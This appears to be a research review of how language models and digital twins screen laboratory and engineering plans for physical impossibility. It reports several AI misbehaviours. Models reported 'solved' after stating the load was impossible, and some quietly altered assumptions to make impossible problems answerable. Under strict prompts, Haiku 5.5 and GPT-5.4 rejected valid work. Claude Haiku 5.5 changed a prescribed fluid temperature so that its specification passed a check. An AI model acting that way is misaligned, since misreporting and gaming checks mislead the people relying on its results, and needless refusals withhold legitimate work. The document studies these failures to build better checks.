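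The table shows the main set, whose smallest margin is 0.3 per cent. A calculated limit counts as precise if its error is less than half its problem's margin.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems flagged (of 38) | Limits precise (of 10) | No answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
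| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected all 32 impossible problems in a finer set, with margins as small as 0.01 per cent. In total, each model rejected all 70 impossible problems and none of the 70 valid ones.

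Opus 5 rejected one in 20 impossible beams and accepted beams loaded 30 per cent beyond their collapse load. Poor calculation cannot explain this, because the model solved all 20 valid beams and calculated the beam limits with an error of about 0.01 per cent.

The other low scores have different causes. Gemini 4 Argon accepted only two impossible beams. It gave no answer for the other 15, mostly because it reached the 45-minute time limit, and the study counts these as misses. GPT-6-Luna rejected nearly all the impossible beams but also 15 of the 20 valid ones, so its high beam score is weak evidence that it can tell them apart.

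The beam problem probably encourages models to report "solved" because it asks for one status covering four quantities, three of which do not depend on the stated load. Only the fourth, the bending moment that remains after loading and unloading, has no value if the beam collapses first. In one reply, Opus 5 correctly stated that a load of 2.211 times the basic load exceeded the collapse limit of 1.701, but then gave the remaining moment for a beam at the point of collapse and reported "solved".

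Yang and Wang sorted 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted an impossible problem. In 27 replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or gave a limit below the requested value. In another 29, the models gave answers that fit an altered problem, such as one in which the stronger of two steel sections governed the joint. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. The alterations appeared only where they made an impossible problem solvable, and the same models followed the correct rule on valid problems, so the requested value seems to have influenced which assumption they chose.

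The original beam text did not include the rule for the joint, which could excuse some of these replies. After Yang and Wang added the rule and said the data were exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams. Thirteen of those 15 replies also included a statement that the load could not be reached.

### Asking only whether it can be done

The feasibility-only question, which leaves out the task, is whether a beam can carry the stated load without collapsing or whether a disk can reach the stated speed without bursting. The model answers yes or no and gives a one-sentence reason.

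Yang and Wang tested the feasibility-only question on 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and passed all 40 valid ones. When it had to give full answers on the same designs, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was asked the feasibility-only question about the beams alone, rejected all 20 impossible beams with no false alarms.

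Opus 5 rejected all ten beams that were 0.03 or 0.1 per cent over the limit, although it had accepted all ten in full answers. It also passed all ten that were below the limit by the same margins, so it had not simply become more likely to reject any beam.

The gain was smaller for GPT-6-Luna. It rejected 14 of 20 impossible disks, about as many as in its full answers, but it wrongly rejected none of the 20 valid disks, down from between 10 and 13.

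The short question also seems to be faster to run. Yang and Wang started all 80 of Opus 5's feasibility calls within 45 minutes, while the same number of full-answer calls took more than nine hours. Other runs on the same subscription may account for part of the difference.

These results come from a narrow test. Yang and Wang point out that they used two problem families with one scalar limit each and few problems per condition, and that they asked only three models the feasibility-only question. Models such as Opus 5.5, which already rejected everything in full answers, could not have improved with that question. The test also does not show that Opus 5 had detected the violation while writing its full answers, because the feasibility-only question was a different task, given in a separate call.

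A more important limitation for research plans is that the question named the failure to look for, collapse or bursting, and the problem text contained every number needed to check for it. A protocol may have a hundred settings and no indication of which one is at fault. Nobody has tested whether a general question such as "can this protocol work?" would benefit in the same way, and the models in *PHYSDOX*, which had to judge whole protocols without solving anything, missed many faults.

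### Changes that helped less

Rewording the rule for declining was the smallest change. The ordinary prompt tells the model to report "cannot solve" if it cannot give a valid answer. The reworded prompt tells it to do so if any requested quantity has no valid value. On the 20 impossible beams of the main set, Opus 5's rejections rose from 3 to 10. Giving each answer its own status, so that the model could decline one quantity and still answer the other three, raised rejections to 14. Neither change caused a false alarm.

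The next table shows the results for the new designs. Each cell gives the number of impossible designs rejected, then the number of valid ones flagged, each out of 20.

| Request | Opus 5, beams | Opus 5, disks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | GPT-6-Luna, disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One status, reworded rule | 8 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 15 / 10 |
| A status for each answer | 12 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 11 / 13 |
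| One status, with the limit stated | 19 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 12 |
| A status for each answer, with the limit stated | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 13 |
| Feasibility only | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 14 / 0 |

The advantage of separate statuses did not carry over to the new designs. Separate statuses helped Opus 5 on beams, though not by a statistically significant amount, and both Opus 5 and GPT-6-Luna did worse with them on disks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did equally well with and without them. No model was run on the new designs with the ordinary wording, so the gain from rewording alone is untested there. Even with the reworded rule, Opus 5 accepted more than half of the impossible designs.

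Knowing the cause would make it easier to choose a remedy. A plausible explanation is that models accept an impossible problem because rejecting it would mean giving up the valid answers too. If so, Opus 5 should reject fewer impossible beams when more of the requested answers are valid. Yang and Wang predicted that rejections would fall by at least 30 percentage points as the number of valid answers went from zero to three, but rejections rose from 14 of 20 to 18 of 20.

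Giving the models a tool for running Python code made no detectable difference. Of the 38 impossible problems in the main set, Opus 5 rejected 10 without the tool and 10 with it. Fable 5.1 rejected 32 without it and 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In 22 of the 28 problems that Opus 5 accepted with the tool, its code had printed a limit below the requested value, so one more line of code comparing the two numbers would have caught the error.

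Asking for the limit as one of the questions did not help either. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 5.5 together accepted 15 impossible beams in this version, and in 11 of them they reported a limit below the stated load. In one reply, Gemini gave a limit of 1.162 for a problem with a stated load of 1.511, yet still gave the status as "solved". A program that compared the two figures would have caught all 11. This is the best evidence for leaving the comparison to software, although Yang and Wang did not run such a program as a check.

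The reference sheet had the strongest effect in full answers. It gave the certified limit and whether the requested value was above or below it. With the sheet, the models rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs under a single status and 80 of 80 with a status for each answer. But they may only have followed the word "above", so the result does not show that they compared the numbers. The sheet is of little use as a screen, because anyone who can write it already knows whether the plan exceeds the limit.

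### A stricter request can just reject more

Yang and Wang also told models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine and "cannot solve" would earn nothing. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns on average

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. The prompt announced these points but did not train the model with them. It also reminded the model that declining was an option, so the effect may not come from the penalty itself.

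| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems flagged (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 1 → 7 | 9 → 18 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 → 6 | 5 → 18 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 → 14 | 17 → 18 | 0 → 10 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 → 18 | 12 → 18 | 0 → 23 |

The two Opus models improved without any false alarms, although they still accepted most of the impossible beams. Haiku 5.5 mostly became more cautious. It flagged 23 of 38 valid problems, citing only uncertainty or the penalty in 17 of them. The scoring rule encourages this because declining a problem scores zero whether the problem is valid or impossible.

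A larger study, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows the same trade-off in machine-learning methodology rather than physics. The researchers took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, leaving out the results, and asked 12 models whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. An unsound proposal might use unfair comparisons or let test data leak into training. A laboratory could usually still run it, so the study does not measure how well models detect physical impossibility.

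With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0 per cent of the unsound proposals and 91.8 per cent of the sound ones. With a stricter prompt, which told them to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 19.9 per cent for unsound proposals and 36.2 per cent for sound ones.

The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals roughly measures how well the models told them apart. It was 18 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so on average the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals of both kinds without improving their judgement. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 recognised 74.6 per cent of the sound proposals with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict prompt, because its false approvals fell from 71.8 to 27.8 per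 cent, further than its recognition of sound proposals, which fell from 97.2 to 66.4 per cent.

The labels in this study are imperfect because they come from conference reviewers who had seen the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing results. By these judgements, the ordinary prompt still produced 64.8 per cent false approvals. The strict prompt cut them to 15.0 per cent but recognised only 32.5 per cent of the sound proposals. It also raised the average macro-F1 from 48.9 to 56.5, so a laboratory that receives mostly poor proposals might still prefer it.

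A laboratory that tests a prompt only on faulty plans can easily mistake extra caution for better judgement. GPT-5.4 with the strict prompt would score 100 per cent on such a test. The feasibility-only question looks better than the strict prompt because it led Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to reject more impossible designs while still passing every valid one.

### A procedure for asking

The results suggest the following way to ask a model about a suspected limit. It is meant for limits that have no ready formula or solver, since software can calculate the others directly.

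1. Name one condition that the plan must meet, such as "the disk reaches 21,000 rpm without bursting", and collect the values and assumptions that bear on it.
2. In a new conversation, ask only whether the plan can meet this condition. Require a yes or no, the limit as a number with its unit, and the margin in per cent.
3. In another new conversation, ask for the limit alone and leave out the value that the plan requests.
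4. Let software calculate the margin from each limit and the value in the plan. It should flag the plan if the model answered "no" or if either margin shows a violation. It should pass the plan only if all the answers agree, and treat a missing answer as "not checked".
5. Mix in plans that are known to work, without marking them, and count how many the procedure flags.

Software would find that the speed requested for the disk in the earlier example is 10.7 per cent above the limit, and would flag the plan even if the model had answered "yes". If the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, a person should look at the plan before anyone rejects it.

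Direct evidence supports only parts of this procedure. The separate yes-or-no question worked for the beams and disks described above. Yang and Wang also tested asking for the limit alone, and 116 of 120 answers in the main set were precise enough. However, GPT-6.1-Sol, which rejected every impossible problem, was once wrong by 33 per cent when calculating a beam's limit. This is a reason to compare the two calls before trusting either.

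The rest is inference. Nobody has tested a feasibility question that also asks for the limit and the margin, and the extra work might bring back some of the problems seen with full answers. If it does, the laboratory can return to the plain yes-or-no question and take the limit from the other call. The altered beam problems suggest that leaving out the requested value should keep the model from choosing an assumption that makes the value attainable, but no experiment has isolated this effect. The case for having software compare the two numbers rests on replies in which the model printed both and drew the wrong conclusion. Yang and Wang suggest asking a feasibility question before requesting a full answer, but only as something to test.

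The more known-good plans a laboratory uses in the fifth step, the more precisely it can estimate the false-alarm rate. Opus 5 raised no false alarms on 40 valid designs, but its true rate could still be about 7 per cent, which would mean about 70 false alarms in a laboratory that receives 980 workable plans. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a laboratory needs about 300 known-good plans with no false alarms. Some of these plans should lie close to the limit, where a model that is merely cautious is most likely to raise a false alarm.

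The laboratory also needs plans known to be impossible, which it can make by changing one value in a good plan. Yang and Wang advise repeating the test on both good and impossible plans whenever the model, its service or the answer format changes. Opus 5's rejections fell from 29 to 12 while its name stayed the same, which suggests repeating the test on a fixed schedule as well.

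## Trying the plan in simulation

Asking a model a yes-or-no question works when somebody has already identified the limit to check. But plans also fail in ways that nobody thought to ask about, such as when a robot arm pushes a sample plate against a closed lid. A laboratory can find some of these faults by first running the whole plan on a digital twin, a computer model of a particular laboratory or instrument.

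"It passed simulation" can mean very different things. Suppose a language model has written a program that makes robots fill a plate with small samples, seal it, heat it and measure the light it gives off. The laboratory can run four tests on the program, each needing a more detailed model than the last.

| Test | A fault it can find | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code parse? | A missing bracket | A command that the robot does not have |
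| Do the devices accept the commands? | A command that the robot does not have | A plate pushed into a device whose lid is closed |
| Does the motion avoid collisions? | A plate pushed into a device whose lid is closed | A seal left on the plate during the measurement |
| Does the simulated process behave as the plan says? | A heater too weak to reach the planned temperature | Evaporation, if the model leaves it out |

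Anyone judging whether a check was adequate should ask which of these tests the plan passed.

### PRISM: write, simulate, revise

Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system at Argonne National Laboratory that takes a plan through the first three tests. It works as follows:

1. Language models write the procedure in plain English. In the main version, one instance collects a procedure from the web, another turns it into steps, and two more criticise and correct the steps.
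2. A model translates the steps into robot commands. "Seal the plate" becomes several commands, because an arm first has to fetch the plate and carry it to the sealing machine.
3. The laboratory's control software confirms that each device exists, can perform the requested action and has the inputs it needs.
4. The same control software runs the protocol, but sends its commands to the digital twin instead of the robots.
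5. If the twin detects an error, the run stops and the model receives a description of it in English. The model revises the protocol, and the cycle repeats until a run finishes without errors.
6. A scientist reads the final version before the robots run it.

Hsu and colleagues built the twin from three-dimensional drawings of the robots, added solid surfaces and moving joints, and placed the robots as they stand in the real room. The twin reports unexpected collisions, plates that are not where the arm reaches for them, and movements beyond a robot's range. It ignores intended contact, such as a gripper touching the plate it picks up.

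The main test was quantitative PCR, a method that copies a stretch of DNA and measures the amount by its fluorescence. The correct protocol has 18 robot actions. Of the six models, only GPT-5 wrote it correctly on the first attempt. The other five left out the commands that open the heating device and the plate reader, so the robot arm would have pushed the plate against a closed device. After an error message about one device, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the commands for both, so they needed two simulation runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported error each time and needed three.

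Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed on its third run, but its protocol never removed the seal from the plate before the measurement. The twin reported no error because a sealed plate can enter a reader without colliding with anything. One of the six protocols that passed the twin was therefore unfit to run. A researcher noticed the omission and wrote an error message by hand, and the model then added the step.

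Having a model review its own plan instead of running it in the twin can leave physical faults undetected. Hsu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for mistakes in a harder plan, which left two plates in the same reader. The model found the conflict and moved the first plate to a shared transfer position, which blocked the second plate. It found and corrected that problem in a second review. It then marked the protocol as ready, although the devices were still closed and some plates were turned the wrong way for the arm. The model fixed a conflict visible in the text but missed faults that depend on the shape and state of the equipment. This was one model and one plan, so it gives no error rate.

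In a second task, a cell-staining procedure called Cell Painting, all six models wrote protocols that passed in the twin on the first run. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the difficulty lies in adding dyes and washing cells in the right order. The twin doesn't simulate liquids, chemistry or biology, so it would also have passed a protocol with ten times too much dye.

The robots ran one of the system's PCR protocols from start to finish. Hsu and colleagues report strong signals in the test samples and none above background in the controls, in line with the same experiment done by hand. They ran only this kind of protocol on real equipment, so their work doesn't show how often a protocol that passes in the twin succeeds in the lab. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably omit fewer steps for handling lids, but they would not improve the twin's ability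 to detect a seal.

### What happens to the liquid

A motion simulator cannot detect some faults, such as contamination. Suppose a robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, which should contain no DNA. If the tip carries over 0.1 microlitres of a sample with a million copies per microlitre, the control receives 100,000 copies and gives a signal, which invalidates the experiment even though every movement was correct.

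*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) checks for such faults without simulating the liquid. The system gives a language model the robot's program, a description of the robot's commands and 22 written rules for five kinds of laboratory procedure. One rule requires a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control. The model identifies which procedure the program carries out, goes through the rules and names any samples that break them.

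The test used 24 programs, 13 of which contained one planted error each. The other 11 came from the robot maker's tutorials and protocol library, but two of these turned out to reuse tips in a way that breaks the rules, so 15 programs were faulty and nine were sound. With the rules, all five language models caught every planted error and wrongly flagged between one and three of the sound programs. Without the rules, they still caught every planted error but wrongly flagged between three and eight sound programs. The rules alone, applied as a search for patterns in the code, missed five faulty programs. Catching four of those required following the program's logic, for example through a loop that reuses a tip by default.

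So the rules mainly prevented false alarms. With them, a model that anyone can download did as well as the best commercial ones. Setty and colleagues report this as an F1 score of 0.97, but the sample is too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. One false alarm in nine sound programs is compatible with a true rate from below 1 to almost 50 per cent. Catching all 13 planted errors is also compatible with missing about a fifth of such errors in the long run.

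Each planted error also broke a rule that was already on the list. Setty and colleagues say so and call the test a measure of rule coverage. The test doesn't show how the system would handle a mistake that no rule covers.

Even when the program is correct, a tip can fall off or some of the liquid can stay inside it. Checking the code cannot predict these failures, so AEGIS also monitors the pipette with a camera. In recorded runs, the camera system caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal samples. In live runs with red or yellow dye, it caught three of five incomplete transfers of each colour. It caught none of five with water, which is nearly invisible in a clear tip. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failure, which can be too late to protect the next sample if it shares the same tip.

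### Comparing what the instruments did

A program can also run without errors but carry out a different experiment from the one requested. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) detects this using a twin of a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron, where researchers study materials with intense X-rays. The twin runs the beamline's own control scripts and records every change in motor position, temperature setting and detector, along with the time. *EnvTrace* then compares this record, called the execution trace, with the trace of a reference program for the same request.

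In one task, the user asks for a map of a sample 0.3 mm wide and 0.6 mm high, with measurements every 0.15 mm across and every 0.2 mm up, for a total of 3 × 4 = 12 points. A program written by the open model Athene-v2 loops through the right coordinates, but it uses the command that moves the sample *by* a distance instead of *to* a position, so each coordinate is added to the previous position. In the vertical direction, the first four measurements fall at 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 mm instead of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 mm. By the end, the sample has moved 1.8 mm across and 3.6 mm up, far outside the planned area. The code parses, the motors accept every command and the detector takes 12 measurements, so only the positions in the trace show the error.

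Comparing the program texts would have been a poor substitute for scoring the traces. On 20 tasks with loops and conditions, Athene-v2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both averaged 57 out of 100 for textual similarity to the references, but their trace scores averaged 58 and 88, respectively.

The trace score depends mostly on whether the right devices changed to the right values in the right order, and otherwise on timing and, where relevant, temperature. Most of the commercial models scored above 97 on 116 short requests. On the 20 harder ones, the best model scored about 90, close to the 94 and 85 scored by two beamline scientists who wrote their own programs.

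False alarms are the main weakness of this method for screening plans. GPT-5 solved the mapping task with a zigzag path, which covers the same 12 points with less movement if the sample starts at the corner. Its trace score was 65, not far above the 53 of the program that left the sample area. A stricter pass-or-fail comparison rejected 45 per cent of one scientist's programs and 60 per cent of the other's, even after debugging in the simulator. Van der Vleuten and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguity in the requests, such as where the sample should end up after a scan. A person therefore needs to look at the two traces to decide whether a mismatch is a fault.

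The twin also leaves out most of the physics. It produces no X-ray images and doesn't model exactly how the sample stage heats up. A plan to heat a sample faster than the stage can could produce a perfect list of commands and still be impossible.

### A simulation that settles in the wrong state

The fourth kind of test, simulating the process itself, can find such a fault, but only if the simulation represents the right apparatus. Joo, Han and colleagues (November 2026), in *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications*, measured how often eight language models get this wrong. Each model had to turn a plain description of an air-conditioning system into a specification from which software builds a physical simulation. The description gave operating values such as temperatures and flows, and the model had to choose the components, connect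 them and pick their sizes with the help of a guide.

They graded each specification by how far it got:

1. The file is well formed and its values lie in a physical range.
2. The software can build a simulation from it.
3. The simulation runs and settles into a steady state.
4. Temperatures, humidity and air flow match those of a reference model that the language model never saw.

Joo and colleagues set the range of acceptable results by changing each component size in the reference by 20 per cent in both directions and recording how far the results moved. A model passed if its results fell within that range, so its component sizes could differ slightly from the reference. After a failure, the model received the error message and could try again up to three times.

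Of 560 trials, 372 (66.4 per cent) reached the fourth level. Seven of the eight models each produced a working simulation in at least 98.6 per cent of their trials, and the simulation settled in at least 80 per cent. The rate at which these seven matched the reference ranged from 50.0 to 98.6 per cent. In 93 of the 188 failed trials, the best attempt had settled into the wrong state, which the first three levels did not detect.

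Most of these errors involved a desiccant rotor, a slowly turning wheel that removes moisture from one air stream and releases it into a second, heated one. If the heater for the second stream is too large, the wheel gets too hot and the whole system settles at different temperatures. In one settled simulation of a test chamber, the system delivered air almost 19 °C too warm. A simulation with a working rotor counted as settled only if temperatures were steady and the moisture leaving one stream matched the moisture entering the other to within 5 per cent. These results broke no law of physics. The simulations were correct, but the systems they described were not the ones requested.

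The language models were only partly to blame. In 39 of the 93 trials, the sizing guide allowed either of two heaters, and the reference happened to use the one the model didn't choose. If those trials counted as passes, the overall rate would be 73.4 per cent. In a real plan, this would be a gap to ask the author about, like the radar protocol's missing chirp rate.

A more basic problem is that a new experiment has no reference model, since a laboratory that already had one would have little need for a language model to build another. The nearest substitutes are measurements from similar equipment, a model built independently by a second person, or a hand calculation of the quantity the plan depends on. The reference models in this study had not themselves been compared with measurements, although earlier work had tested the underlying software on a real installation.

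### When a pass carries over to the laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, says a simulation must be accurate enough that safe behaviour in it guarantees safe behaviour in reality, and fast enough to use before each operation. It suggests simple models for routine steps and detailed ones for extreme conditions or reactions that might run out of control. It also asks for a simulation of the whole path to the final state, since a reactor can end at a safe temperature after passing through a dangerous one.

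There is little evidence on how often existing twins meet this requirement. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that AI systems write for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, and notes that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in a simulator also work in the physical world. PRISM is typical in this respect, with only one kind of protocol confirmed on real equipment.

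Missing physics is the easiest gap to explain, since a twin that doesn't model liquids cannot detect a contaminated control. Wrong material data are harder to notice because the simulation looks complete. For example, a plan might allow 60 seconds for heat to spread through a steel plate 20 mm thick. The time needed is roughly L²/α, where L is the thickness and α is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly a material evens out temperature differences. Ordinary carbon steel has an α of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, which gives 29 seconds. Stainless steel has an α of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s, which gives 100 seconds. If the simulator uses the value for carbon steel but the laboratory's plate is stainless, the plan will pass in simulation even though 60 seconds is too short for the real plate.

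Equipment also changes after it is measured. The AEGIS camera system scores how unusual each pipetting movement looks, and the score for normal movements doubled from one session to another because of lighting and similar conditions. Setty and colleagues therefore recalibrate it at the start of every run. The beamline twin can load the latest recorded state of the real instruments before a simulation, so it doesn't start with outdated motor positions. *Safe-SDL* recommends comparing predictions with observations throughout. A growing difference means either the model or a sensor has become unreliable, and the laboratory should restrict automatic operation until it knows which.

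### Plans that exploit the simulator

The errors above are accidents, but others appear because a program searches for whatever the simulator will accept. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known collection of such cases. In it, researchers describe what happened when they had programs evolve designs by repeated variation and selection.

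In one case, physicists searched for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search returned one with very low energy, in which all the atoms sat at the same point. The energy formula had worked well for ordinary arrangements, and nobody had thought to exclude this one. In another case, a program that controlled the braking of landing aircraft learned to apply a force so large that the number overflowed and the computer stored it as zero. This earned a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft. A third kind of error gave simulated creatures free energy for walking. They sank into the floor between two time steps without the simulator detecting a collision, and gained the energy from the force that then pushed them out.

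A search can favor designs that exploit simulator errors because it tries many candidates and keeps those that score well. If one in 10,000 designs triggers an error that makes it look excellent, a person who tests five will probably never encounter one, while a program that tests a million will find about a hundred and may rank them first. The risk is greatest when a program uses a simulator to search for new apparatus. A loop like PRISM's, which revises a protocol until the simulator stops reporting errors, also favors protocols that exploit simulator errors, but much more weakly. Hsu and colleagues report no case of a model exploiting an error in their digital twin.

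Joo and colleagues recently reported similar cases. When a simulation failed at the fourth level, the error message gave the permitted temperature range. In 13 of the 372 successful trials, the specification passed with an operating value different from the one prescribed in the description. In one of these trials, Claude Haiku 5.5 had chosen a heater twice as large as the reference, and the exhaust air came out too hot. The model kept the heater and lowered the temperature of the heating fluid from the prescribed 142 °C to 117 °C. This brought the exhaust temperature into the permitted range, and the specification passed. The test did not check temperatures inside the system, where the air leaving the heater was 13 °C colder than it should have been.

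This exploited the test rather than a mistake in the physics, and the model may just have been trying to fix the reported error. For a laboratory the result is much the same, because the plan that passes is no longer the one somebody wanted to test. Joo and colleagues found the 13 cases by comparing each passing specification with the original description, which requires no simulation. Any laboratory that lets a model revise a plan after errors can do the same with the final version. It can also keep one check out of the revision loop, so that the model can't adjust the plan to that check's error messages.

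### Testing the simulator's verdict

Four tests help to decide whether to believe a simulation, and most take less work than building it did.

Start by halving the time step. A simulator calculates the state of a system at separate moments, and a step that is too long can create behaviour that the real system does not have. Take a frictionless pendulum that swings once a second, with position x, speed v and ω = 2π per second. The simplest method, called Euler's method, moves it forward by a time h with

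x_new = x + hv and v_new = v − hω²x.

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values gives

v_new² + ω²x_new² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²),

so the energy grows at every step, although nothing drives the pendulum.

| Time step | Energy after 10 seconds (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 51 |
| 0.005 s | 7.2 |
| 0.0025 s | 2.7 |
| Exact solution | 1 |

Even with a seemingly reasonable step of 0.01 seconds, or a hundred steps to each swing, the simulation would pass a plan for a device that keeps swinging without power, even if friction took away a fifth of its energy every second. Halving the step reveals the error because the result changes a lot. How much change is acceptable depends on the margin. If a simulation predicts 78 °C for a part that fails at 80 °C, and halving the step moves the prediction by 3 °C, the result is not precise enough to show whether the part would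 fail. The same applies to grid spacing in simulations that divide space into cells.

An energy conservation check finds the pendulum's fault from a single run. Energy in minus energy out should equal the change in stored energy, and the same holds for mass. The size of any imbalance limits what the simulation can establish. Joo and colleagues checked all their reference models this way and found that the energy balance of one rotor was off by 8 per cent, so a plan that depends on a 3 per cent saving in that rotor could not rely on the model. They also checked limits set by the second law of thermodynamics, for example that no heater delivers air hotter than the fluid that heats it. A conservation check does not catch a wrong component, because an oversized heater still conserves energy.

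A second solver, meaning another numerical method or another program, exposes errors in the first. If the second solver updates the pendulum's speed first and then uses the new speed to update its position, the energy stays within a few per cent of its starting value at the same step of 0.01 seconds. The two methods' results would differ by a factor of about 50, which would prompt somebody to investigate. But both solvers will make the same error on the steel plate if both use the value for carbon steel, so whoever sets up the second model should look up the material data independently.

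The last test is to simulate a plan that is known to fail. As in the tests of language models, the laboratory can plant one fault in a plan that works. An old experiment that failed for a known reason is even better, because nobody designed its fault to suit the simulator. A reasonable minimum is one such case for each type of fault, with at least one close to the limit. PRISM's twin would have passed a protocol with the peeling step removed, so running one would have shown the researchers, before the first real plan, that the twin does not check for seals. A laboratory can then add the missing rule to the simulator or add the item to the list of things a person has to check.

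## What human reviewers add

In the tests of *PRISM*, a researcher noticed that one protocol left the seal on the plate, a fault the digital twin had not reported. Expert reviewers can catch such faults because much of what decides whether an experiment works never appears in the plan.

### What the plan leaves out

Some conditions are so obvious to the people involved that nobody writes them down. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Kavli IPMU at the University of Tokyo by a different group from the one behind *PHYSDOX*, compares plans from a researcher and three AI assistants. All four were given the same title, background and goal for a project on the expansion of the early universe. The researcher called the project an internship and planned 12 to 16 weeks of work. The assistants'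 instructions did not mention an internship, and their plans took 12, 15 and 20 months. Any of these plans might suit a longer project, but someone with only the text could not have known that they were too long for this one.

A plan can leave physical conditions unstated in the same way. Suppose it calls for measuring a 1-nanotesla change in a magnetic field with a sensor that resolves 0.1 nanotesla. The sensor is sensitive enough, but if a lift runs behind the laboratory wall, its moving steel may change the field by 100 nanotesla each time it passes. A reviewer who works in the building would know this and could suggest shielding the sensor or measuring at night.

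Experts may also know the condition of the particular instrument. A data sheet describes a spectrometer as it left the factory, but someone who uses it every week may know that part of its detector no longer works. If the plan needs a wavelength that falls on that part, this spectrometer can't make the measurement, although a fully working one of the same model could.

An experienced reviewer also asks what else could produce the expected reading. Suppose a plan calls for shining a lamp on a liquid containing metal particles and using a thermometer to measure how much the particles heat the liquid. The thermometer absorbs light too, so its reading combines two effects. If the lamp warms the thermometer by up to 0.5 °C, a single reading is not enough to determine the particles' effect to within 0.1 °C, however precise the thermometer is. A second run without particles would help separate the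 two effects.

Experts caught 96.5 per cent of the fatal protocols in *PHYSDOX*. The protocols were synthetic, so no reviewer could have known the room or the instrument, and the figure does not measure that local knowledge.

### How people and models score the same plans

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues also compared how people and models rate research plans. For each of eight projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another. Four senior researchers, all co-authors of the study, scored the 32 anonymous plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, scored the same plans in the same way.

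Each cell gives the average score for AI-written plans, followed by the average for human-written ones.

| Aspect | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.77 / 3.69 | 4.88 / 3.75 | 4.96 / 3.75 |
| Suitable methods | 3.46 / 3.72 | 4.71 / 4.13 | 4.50 / 3.75 |
| Resources and tools | 3.55 / 3.38 | 4.34 / 3.13 | 4.38 / 3.25 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | 3.24 / 3.31 | 3.96 / 3.38 | 3.80 / 3.13 |
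| All four | 3.51 / 3.52 | 4.47 / 3.59 | 4.41 / 3.47 |

Human reviewers and models gave the human-written plans about the same overall score. The models rated the AI-written plans almost a point higher than the human-written ones, but the human reviewers rated them no higher.

The models' preference was largest for clarity and resources, at more than a point, and was 0.6 to 0.75 points for methods and feasibility. This resembles scaffold bias, since a tidy structure and a long list of tools raised the scores most. The preference remained when a model scored the plans before guessing who had written them. Both models gave their highest average score to the plans by ChatGPT, so they did not favour their own company's product.

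Liu and colleagues call the preference a bias. No correct scores exist for these plans, so the models' scores may reflect merits that people missed. But a laboratory that ranks human-written and AI-written plans together by a model's score should expect the AI-written ones to rank highest. Removing names from the plans would not prevent this. Both models correctly identified all 32 plans as human-written or AI-written, while people recognised 79 per cent of the AI-written plans and 72 per cent of the human-written ones.

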